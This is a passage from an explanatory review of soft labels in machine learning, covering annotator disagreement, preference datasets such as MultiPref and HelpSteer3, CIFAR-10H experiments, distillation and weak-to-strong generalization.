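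| Split of five votes | Entropy of the label (nats) | Frequency if the true share is 0.7 | Frequency if the true share is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 17% | 59% |
| 4–1 | 0.500 | 39% | 33% |
| 3–2 | 0.673 | 44% | 8% |

If 70% of people would choose one answer and 30% the other, a majority vote of five randomly chosen labellers picks the less popular answer 16% of the time. All five agree about one time in six, which makes the population look unanimous.

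On average, small samples of votes make people look more united than they are. The entropy of a true 70/30 split is 0.611 nats, but the average entropy of labels built from five votes is 0.491. With 100 votes, the average is only about 0.005 nats too low. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) points out that earlier work on preserving disagreement has not dealt with this bias.

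Five votes per item are often too few to rank items correctly by how much people agree on them. Suppose 90% of labellers would choose the most common label for one item, and 70% would for another. Five votes on each will put the two items in the right order 63% of the time, tie them 26% and reverse them 10%.

Sampling error also makes it hard to judge a model that predicts vote shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements competition, in which teams predicted how annotators had voted. In the largest of its four datasets, about five people on average judged whether each social media reply was ironic. For one reply, all three voters said yes, so the official soft label gave "ironic" a probability of 1. If only 70% of people would have found it ironic, three voters would still all have said yes 34% of the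 time.

The best system on this dataset was off by about 0.21 on average in its predicted share of "ironic" votes, slightly better than the error of about 0.26 from predicting the same distribution for every item. Much of the remaining error may come from the labels. Even if a system predicted a true share of 0.7 exactly, its prediction would differ from the share among five voters by 0.17 on average.

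### Who the voters were

The standard error assumes that the voters are a random sample of the people whose opinion you want, but most items get votes from whoever was available. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators of VariErr, the dataset in which people reviewed their own labels, differed in how often they used each label. The split on an item therefore depends partly on which annotators voted.

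Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and traced it to the data, the task and the annotators. They distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it couldn't. One systematic pattern is that more agreeable people tend to rate more leniently. For random variation, they cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

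People also disagree more on fine-grained scales than on yes-or-no questions, and their answers shift with tiredness and the order of the items. Xu and Jurgens object to treating disagreement as a fixed property of a dataset, because different instructions could have produced a different split of answers on the same items.

The results of the 2025 competition suggest that annotators' habits are predictable. The top three systems overall first predicted how each annotator would vote and then combined those predictions into a soft label. The winning team found that showing its model examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a lot, while adding demographic information made almost no difference. But Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test whether these systems could predict the votes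 of new people, which they would need to do to correct a soft label for an unrepresentative group of annotators.

### How often people agree about AI responses

Developers of language models often collect *preference labels*, each recording which of two responses to a prompt is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes for two datasets previously available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five.

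Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs for which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers also report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their version, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

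*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a newer dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and languages. It reports much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.890, but that figure counts only the three votes on each pair that agreed most with each other, and excludes pairs on which even those three were far apart.

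Suppose three of five annotators judge response A better and the other two judge response B better. The cleaning removes the two dissenting votes. A soft label for A would be 0.6 if built from all five votes, but 1 if built from the remaining three. Wang and colleagues also recruited annotators more strictly, which may well have raised agreement, but the published kappa can't show by how much.

Other datasets have too few votes per pair. For one of its sources, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard every comparison with fewer than two labels. With two votes, the share preferring either response can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

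#### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and assigned causes to the disagreements. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out two rarer causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
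| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Errors played a part in only 14% and 24% of these disagreements. In most of the others, as with the gold and silver necklaces, the vote share reflects a real difference in what people want. But when a response contains an error, some annotators may have missed it, and a soft label of 0.7 for the other response then understates how much better it is.

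The percentages are fairly rough. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses instead of asking the annotators, and when three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. The causes also depend on the prompts, as the two rows on refusals and safety show.

### Strength ratings and stated confidence

If you can't collect more votes, you can ask each annotator how strong their preference is. HelpSteer3-Preference uses six levels, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. People don't all use such scales in the same way, so probabilities derived from these levels may be unreliable.

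For general, science and programming prompts, annotators hired through Scale AI most often called one response "better". Annotators hired through another company, Translated, worked on prompts in languages other than English, and their combined ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the prompts in other languages were easier, so the responses differed less. If the training explains the difference, the same rating would mean different things in different parts of the dataset. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had a similar problem with their slider, so they rescaled each person's ratings before comparing them.

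Strength ratings do seem to carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to stored information about them. Ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers:

- When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%).
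- When they had first called it "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%).

A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Having only ten participants makes it even less certain.

We can roughly convert these figures into soft labels. If someone picks a given response with the same probability p each time, and the two choices are independent, the choices will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, a match rate of 58.6% corresponds to p = 0.71 and a rate of 73.9% to p = 0.85. Even for a response rated "much better", a label of 1 would therefore be too high, at least as a prediction of what the same person would choose three days later.

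Consistent annotators may still be poorly calibrated, because someone can make the same mistake twice with the same confidence. Checking calibration requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for preferences about style. For factual questions, researchers can mix in items that experts have already checked, then correct the stated probabilities of annotators who are overconfident.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

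Collecting more votes works well when people's mistakes are independent. If each voter has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of a hundred is almost always right.

But suppose that 80% of people believe a common misconception about chemistry. A majority vote among five people will be wrong 94% of the time. In 74% of cases, at least four of the five will choose the wrong answer, so the soft label will give it a probability of at least 0.8. With a hundred voters, that probability will be close to 0.8. A student that learns this label assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip.

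The sampling error of this label is small, and its entropy of 0.5 nats is lower than that of a 70/30 split in favour of the right answer. No one could detect the problem from the votes alone. Xu and Jurgens similarly note that the real experts may be outnumbered in majority votes on difficult tasks. They also warn that agreement measures such as kappa don't distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable annotators.

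The usual quality checks don't solve this, because they often measure agreement too. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, but report that including them didn't change the main conclusions. Nie and colleagues mixed in test items on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who disagreed with that majority too often. HelpSteer3-Preference drops outlying votes on each pair. These methods help remove careless annotators, but an expert who notices an error that four other people missed also looks like an outlier.

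Using language models as annotators can make agreement even less informative. *TaP* (2025) compared preferences on 300 prompts and found that models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, considerably more often than people did. The models also agreed with people about 80% of the time or more, so their choices partly reflected what people care about. But similar models can share a bias. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled some earlier preference datasets, tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. Five copies of GPT-4 might therefore all choose the worse response.

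Records of votes also can't show how training on them affects a student. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT, a language model from 2018, matched the spread of human opinion poorly after training on single labels, even on items where its top answer agreed with the majority. The student didn't learn human uncertainty from hard labels alone, but finding out whether soft labels would have helped requires training two students on the same items and changing only the labels.

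## Experiments that train on human label distributions

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, published as *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They trained networks to classify photos, using either one label per photo or about 50 people's votes on each photo. Researchers were still using their dataset, CIFAR-10H, in 2026, so much of the evidence comes from the same 10,000 photos.

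### Fifty votes per photo

The photos come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". Peterson and colleagues chose it partly because its images are blurry enough that people disagree about them. People make so few mistakes on sharp photos of clearly different things that we would learn very little from 50 votes.

The researchers recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each person chose one of ten labels for each of 200 photos. An obvious photo appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. This left 511,400 votes, between 47 and 63 per photo. About 30% of the photos accounted for most of the disagreement.

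They then trained eight types of network from scratch on either the vote shares or CIFAR-10's original hard labels. They tested the networks on the rest of CIFAR-10 and on datasets increasingly unlike it. The most distant, ImageNet-Far, includes gazelles labelled as deer and zebras labelled as horses. The table shows averages over the eight networks, with the loss measured against the true class.

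| Test photos | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, hard labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points but cut the loss by about a third. On ImageNet-Far, the hard-label students were right about half the time, yet their loss was higher than the 2.3 they would have got by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, because they were so confident when they were wrong. The soft-label students were much less confident in their mistakes and only slightly less confident in their correct answers.

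#### Human votes compared with other soft labels

Any label that discourages full confidence might have had this effect, whether or not it came from people. To test this, Peterson and colleagues trained the same networks on CIFAR-10's other 50,000 photos, then fine-tuned them on the 10,000 photos that people had voted on, using several types of label. One alternative, *mixup*, blends two photos and combines their hard labels in the same proportions. Another uses the average vote shares of a whole class, so every photo of a cat gets the same soft label.

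The table gives the loss for two of the networks, measured against human votes on held-out photos and against the true classes of 2,000 new photos that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | VGG, human votes | VGG, new photos | PyramidNet, human votes | PyramidNet, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
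| Average votes for the class | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Votes for each photo | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Hard labels sampled from those votes | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Students trained on each photo's votes predicted people's votes best, which is what they were trained to do. Peterson and colleagues conclude from this result that the benefit comes from imitating human uncertainty. On new photos, however, training on the votes for individual photos was hardly better than training on class averages for VGG and slightly worse for PyramidNet. With a third network, a variant of ResNet, mixup gave a loss of 0.43 on the new photos, lower than the 0.48 from soft votes. Labels showing that people confuse cats with dogs therefore helped, but there is less evidence of a benefit from also showing which cats they confuse.

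#### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to a photo to mislead a network. Under a simple one-step attack, networks fine-tuned on hard labels had an average loss of 5.7 and an average accuracy of 21%. Fine-tuning on soft labels from human votes instead gave an average loss of 2.8 and an average accuracy of 25%. Accuracy was higher with soft labels for five of the eight networks and lower for two. A stronger attack, which repeats the small changes many times, reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels.

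The soft-label students were therefore nearly as easy to fool under the stronger attack as the hard-label students. Their loss was lower mostly because they were less certain of their wrong answers, which could be useful if a person reviews uncertain predictions.

### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

Collecting 50 votes can also correct wrong labels. If a photo's CIFAR-10 label is "cat" but most voters call it a dog, a student trained on the votes gets a different top answer as well as a softer label. Peterson and colleagues compared training on the votes with training on the original labels, so their accuracy gains could come from either change.

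Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two. They collected new judgments on part of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from about six people per image. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of images. Scoring the same student models against the new majority labels raised their accuracy by about 3%, all of it on images that people disagreed about.

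They then trained three small networks on either the new top-answer labels or the soft labels, which share the same most likely digit. On disputed digits, soft labels raised accuracy by 0.9, 3.9 and 3.9 percentage points, scored against the original labels. On digits everyone agreed on, the gains were 1.2 to 1.9 points. Accuracy varied by one or two points between training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the accuracy gains less important than the better calibration they found on difficult digits and the more consistent results between training runs.

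### Asking each person for probabilities

Fifty votes per item would be too expensive for most projects. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins and colleagues tried to get similar labels from six people per item by asking each one for more information. They recruited 248 participants to label 1,000 of the CIFAR-10H photos. They chose most of these photos because the original voters had disagreed about them.

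For each photo, participants gave the most probable class and its probability, could add a second class with its own probability, and ticked any classes the photo definitely did not show. The instructions also asked them to imagine how 100 other workers would answer. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the classes the person had not ruled out. They then averaged the six participants' labels.

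To test the labels, they trained networks on 7,000 photos. Only 900 had soft labels, and the rest kept their original hard labels. The table shows results on held-out photos, with the loss measured against the CIFAR-10H votes.

| Labels on the 900 photos | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 votes | 1.33 | 0.201 |
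| Stated probabilities from six people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

The six people's probabilities did about as well as 51 votes, since the difference in loss was well within the margin of error. The equal-probability labels contain no information about the photo, yet they improved calibration as much as the human labels did. Most of the calibration gain here therefore came from no longer training the student to be certain about 900 confusing photos, while the improvement in loss depended more on what people saw in them.

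#### Whether the exact probabilities matter

Collins and colleagues also ran a control that kept each person's top two classes but weighted them equally, even if the person had said "truck 70%, automobile 20%". The loss was 1.300 with equal weights, 1.287 with the stated weights, and 1.281 when the labels also used the classes that people had ruled out. They conclude that the stated probabilities help, but the 95% confidence intervals extended at least 0.06 either way, so the experiment can't distinguish these results. People's choice of the two most likely classes may provide nearly all the benefit.

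Stating probabilities takes longer than voting. Participants took a median of 32 seconds per photo to fill in the whole form, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single vote in CIFAR-10H. Six full answers therefore take 192 seconds and 51 votes take about 92, so using fewer people doesn't save time. Collins and colleagues estimate that six people could name just their top two classes in about 77 seconds, assuming every part of the form takes equally long.

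Asking annotators for a distribution helps more when there are few of them. With one annotator per photo, the loss under an adversarial attack was 12.6 for training on the annotator's stated distribution and 19.2 for training on a single vote. A project that depends on a few specialists, such as chemists checking exam answers, might reasonably spend the extra 30 seconds. It would still need to check the specialists' calibration, because none of these experiments tested experts.

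### When soft labels are worth their cost

Sucholutsky and colleagues made a more general comparison of cost and benefit. They measure a label's information by counting the comparisons it settles, such as whether a photo is closer to "dog" than to "frog". For n photos in k classes, they count

- hard labels: n(k − 1)(n + k)/k comparisons
- soft labels: kn(n + k − 2)/2 comparisons

For 1,000 photos in ten classes, hard labels give about 0.9 million comparisons and soft labels give about 5 million. If a soft label costs ten times as much as a hard one, as they assume, the extra money buys only about 5.5 times the information. The real price can be even higher, since the partial soft labels that Collins and colleagues collected took about 18 times as long as a vote.

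Soft labels can still be the better choice if you have few photos and can't get more. In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues compared label types on a fixed set of items and varied the weights on cost and performance. With few items or few classes, soft labels were at least roughly as good as hard ones at every weighting. With more items and classes, hard labels became preferable for users who cared mainly about cost. Sparse soft labels, which cover only the most relevant classes, often gave the best balance.

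These simulations measure how well labels reveal similarities between items, not how accurate a student becomes, so the researchers also trained image networks on several sets of human labels. In one set, people moved a slider for each of the ten classes to show how well it described the photo. Using all ten values gave a loss of 0.76 on other CIFAR-10 photos, while keeping only the top two for most photos gave 0.46. On ImageNet-Far, keeping four worked best, with a loss of 1.47 compared with 1.60 for all ten. The labels that took the most human effort therefore gave the worst results of those tested on both collections, presumably because people's answers about unlikely classes were mostly noise.

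They also trained students on very few photos, where soft labels should help most. The table includes label smoothing at two strengths.

| Labels | Loss with 80 photos per class | Loss with 8 photos per class |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing, about 5% moved | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Label smoothing, about 20% moved | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Sliders for all ten classes | 1.70 | 2.12 |
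| Typicality ratings | 2.10 | 2.25 |

Soft labels from human votes helped, but label smoothing provided most of the gain without requiring any votes. With 80 photos per class, the CIFAR-10H votes reduced the loss by 0.13 and the stronger smoothing reduced it by 0.09. With eight photos per class, no student did much better than the loss of 2.30 from guessing all classes equally.

Soft labels made from typicality ratings did worse than hard labels. People had rated how typical each photo was of its class, and the researchers used the rating as the probability of that class. But a low rating doesn't mean the annotator is unsure of the class, since a strange-looking dog is still certainly a dog. Confidence ratings for a preference or an exam answer could have the same problem if annotators aren't told clearly what the number should measure.

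### The same votes as soft or hard labels

In these experiments, changing the type of label usually also changed the information in it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh instead kept each photo's votes fixed and gave them to the student as soft labels, as sampled hard labels, or one vote at a time in shuffled order. Soft and sampled labels have the same average loss, so any difference between the trained students would have to come from how training proceeds.

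In one experiment, an 18-layer network was trained from scratch on 80% of the CIFAR-10H photos and tested on the rest. This was repeated ten times with different splits, and the loss was measured against the human votes.

| Labels | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Sampled hard labels | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 |
| Top-answer labels | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 |
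| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.098 |

Models trained on soft labels and on sampled labels performed about equally on every measure. Training on the actual votes in shuffled order gave a loss of 0.494, also too close to theirs to show a difference. Training on top-answer labels gave a much higher loss and almost four times the calibration error, although accuracy was only about one point lower. The top-answer labels here came from the same votes as the soft labels, so corrected labels can't explain the difference.

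Mixup had the highest accuracy but the worst calibration. If only the student's top answer matters, collecting 50 votes per photo is hard to justify on these results. The votes are more useful if someone will act on the student's probabilities.

#### A control that shuffled the votes

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also gave each photo the vote distribution of another photo chosen at random. The student learned almost nothing, with an accuracy of 12% and a loss of 2.297, about the same as guessing all ten classes equally. This shows that the votes have to match the photos, but it is a weak test of whether the uncertainty has to match. A photo of a dog would usually receive votes for some other class, so the student was training on wrong answers. Swapping votes only between photos of the same class would have been a better test. Peterson and colleagues came closer to this with class averages, which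 worked nearly as well on new photos as training on each photo's own votes.

#### When there are only a few votes

To imitate a smaller dataset, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes at random from each photo's full distribution. They tested shuffled votes in two orders. The table shows the average loss over five runs.

| Votes per photo | Soft labels | Sampled hard labels | Shuffled votes, first order | Shuffled votes, second order |
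|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.523 |

Hard labels had a lower loss in all 12 comparisons, and in nine of them they had the lower loss in every run. None of the 12 results was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with only five runs per comparison, none could have been. Five wins out of five happen by chance one time in 32, a p-value of 0.031, while the correction requires at least one p-value below 0.0042, which would have taken at least eight runs.

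The 12 comparisons also give less evidence than 12 independent ones would, because the same soft-label runs serve as the baseline for all three hard-label methods, and two of those methods differ only in the order of the votes. The soft-label loss was higher with 50 votes than with 25, which also suggests that chance noticeably affected the results.

Still, two earlier experiments found a similar effect. Collins and colleagues reduced the loss from 1.37 to 1.28 by showing the student one of the six people's distributions at a time instead of their average. With the 51 votes of CIFAR-10H, the same change reduced it only from 1.33 to 1.29. With several networks, Peterson and colleagues also got slightly better results on new photos from sampled labels than from soft ones. All three experiments used CIFAR-10H photos, so they don't show whether the effect occurs on other data.

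One plausible explanation is that a soft label built from five votes is often wrong and a large network can learn it almost exactly, while hard labels that keep changing have the same average but are harder to memorise. Consistent with this, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that hard labels helped more on photos whose few votes poorly estimated the full distribution, although the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16.

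The benefit depends on resampling the labels often. The loss was 0.503 with a new sample every epoch, 0.546 with one every 5 epochs and 0.669 with one every 50, so the result does not justify collecting only one vote per item.

#### Flatter solutions

Soft and sampled labels led to networks with equally good predictions but different weights. Suppose you move a trained network's weights a small distance d in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The loss rises by about

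½ × λ × d²

where λ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. On average, λ was 242 after training on soft labels and 105 after training on sampled hard labels, so the same small change did about 2.3 times as much damage to the soft-label network. Researchers call a solution with low λ *flat*, and some earlier work links flatness to better performance on new data.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh treat this finding as descriptive because they observed the difference but can't derive it. They can calculate the extra noise that sampling adds to one training step, but not where many such steps will lead. Noise from random sampling can't fully explain the difference, since showing votes in a fixed order involves no new random draws and led to equally flat solutions.

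It is also unclear whether flatness helped. The flattest networks, with a λ of 18, were trained on shuffled distributions and learned almost nothing. Training on sampled labels made the network slightly better at recognising when a photo came from outside its ten classes. One score for this rose from 0.810 to 0.819, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network also reached its best loss about 47 epochs sooner with sampled labels, which would save some computing time.

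Like the main results, these differences come from one dataset and one type of small network. The experiment with few votes was also artificial, because every photo got a fresh random sample from about 50 people. In an ordinary dataset, the same few annotators label many items, so their habits and mistakes recur. Changing how the student receives the votes wouldn't correct those mistakes.

### Language models

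There are fewer controlled experiments on text. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with top-answer labels on two text datasets and on the more ambiguous CIFAR-10H photos. The text datasets were ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, and POPQUORN, which has about seven politeness ratings per text. The table gives averages over ten runs, with KL divergence measured against the human votes.

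| Dataset | Accuracy, top-answer labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, top-answer labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, ambiguous photos | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on all three datasets but improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The text results are therefore weaker than the reported average suggests, though each difference was statistically significant.

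The students' uncertainty also matched human disagreement somewhat better. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the student's prediction and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still too low for a developer to rely on the student's uncertainty to find most of the disputed items.

Singh and colleagues used an existing OpenAI language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. Soft labels might have a larger or smaller effect when training also changes the language model.

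*Learning to vary* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, both small models by 2026 standards, to predict the next word. People often continue the same sentence in different ways, so the training data included several people's words for each context. Both models' predictions moved closer to the range of words that people chose. Models trained on only the most common word also improved in contexts where people mostly chose the same word, as expected from the loss formula, since a top-answer label is nearly correct when almost everyone agrees.

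Experiments on language models can also mix the effect of the labels with that of the training method. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) fine-tunes DeBERTa, a small language model, to find arguments with unstated parts in tweets. Five people labelled each tweet, and the researchers train on either the majority vote or the vote shares. They use class-weighted cross-entropy for the majority votes, but for the vote shares they use a different loss that changes how much each example counts. A difference in results could therefore come from the labels or the loss. Separating the two effects would require training on both types of label with the same loss.

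## Experiments in which another model supplies the labels

A classifier produces a soft label every time it runs, while a person may need half a minute to write one down. In the older experiments with classifiers' soft labels, the supervisor was better at the task than the student. Since 2023, researchers have also studied supervisors that are worse at the task than the student, which resembles people supervising a model that knows more than they do.

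### Distillation from a better model

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) popularised this kind of training in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A well-trained classifier is often so confident that its soft labels are almost hard. They softened the labels by dividing the classifier's scores by a number called the *temperature* before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a network gives a photo scores of 10 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 0 for "teapot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. At a temperature of 4, they are 69%, 25% and 6%, so the student gets a much clearer signal that the photo looks more like a wolf than a teapot.

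In their speech test, networks classified short slices of recordings. The first network, trained on the whole dataset, got 58.9% of the test slices right. A second, trained on the hard labels of 3% of the data, reached 44.5%, even though the researchers stopped training early to limit overfitting. A third, trained on the same 3% but with the first network's soft labels, reached 57.0%, closing 87% of the gap between the first two.

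Softness doesn't explain all of this, because the first network had learned from the other 97% of the data and its labels carried some of that information. The hard labels came from the dataset. To measure the effect of softness alone, you would have to train a third network on the first network's top answers.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained supervisors with and without label smoothing. Smoothing made the supervisors more accurate, but their students did worse than those taught by supervisors trained without it. Smoothing had pushed the network's internal representations of each class into tight clusters, so a dog that looked like a wolf ended up close to every other dog. The supervisor's scores then contained little information about which wrong answers were plausible for a particular photo. As in the simulations by Menon and colleagues,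 accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the probabilities.

### Training on labels from a weaker model

A supervisor that is worse than its student can't offer better knowledge of the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether its labels could still bring out what the student already knows. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Each experiment had three steps:

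1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and used it to label new items.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on true labels − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the supervisor's labels worked as well as true ones. In a side experiment on photos, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on true labels, so its PGR was 58%. A more capable student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% on true labels, so its PGR was 42%. The second student was more accurate despite its lower PGR, so PGR doesn't measure how good a model is.

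The main experiments covered three kinds of task. In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

| Task | Weak labels | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Soft | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Top-answer | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps |
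| Reward modelling | Soft | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

These results don't show which type of label works better. The language and reward modelling tasks both used soft labels, yet their PGRs were very different. Chess used a different type of label, but it also required the model to produce a move instead of choosing between two answers. The models had also seen many chess games before fine-tuning, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model without it. A direct test would give the same student the same supervisor's predictions on the same items, once as probabilities and once as top answers.

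Two other changes helped on particular tasks without changing the type of label. In chess, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the previous one, and the largest students improved considerably. This method gave only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Part of the difficulty in that task was evidently getting the student to use what it already knew.

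### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's prediction matches the supervisor's label. A student that had unlimited data and could match every label would therefore copy the supervisor exactly, and its PGR would be zero. The student can beat the supervisor only if it fails to copy some of the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues saw students imitate their supervisors more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen every item once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires true labels, which wouldn't be available if a person were supervising work she couldn't fully judge.

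In these experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. The researchers suggest that models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least when trained on relatively little data.

#### Same accuracy, different errors

Students can average out scattered errors, as in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, but they can learn to repeat predictable ones. To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues flipped enough true labels to match the accuracy of a real weak model. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on items that were especially easy or hard for a strong model. PGR varied greatly between these sets of labels. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned the errors when these were on the longest prompts.

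A smaller experiment on science questions separated the effects of random and systematic errors. The student was a simple classifier that used all the features another model had extracted from each question, while the supervisor used only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's decisions exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

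The most extreme test made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

Soft labels can help the student detect a systematic error only if the supervisor is less confident on the items it gets wrong. If the supervisor is 95% sure of every wrong answer to a long prompt, its soft labels have nearly the same effect on the student as hard labels. Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. The noise made the labels harder for students to copy, especially early on, but didn't improve the students' final performance.

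A model trained on huge amounts of human writing is probably good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. This may be the biggest difference between the experiments and human supervision. Burns and colleagues warn that imitation could therefore be a worse problem with human supervisors than with small models.

#### Why a student might correct errors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish two ways a student can improve on its supervisor. It can give right answers on items that the supervisor mislabelled (*pseudolabel correction*) or on items that the supervisor didn't label (*coverage expansion*).

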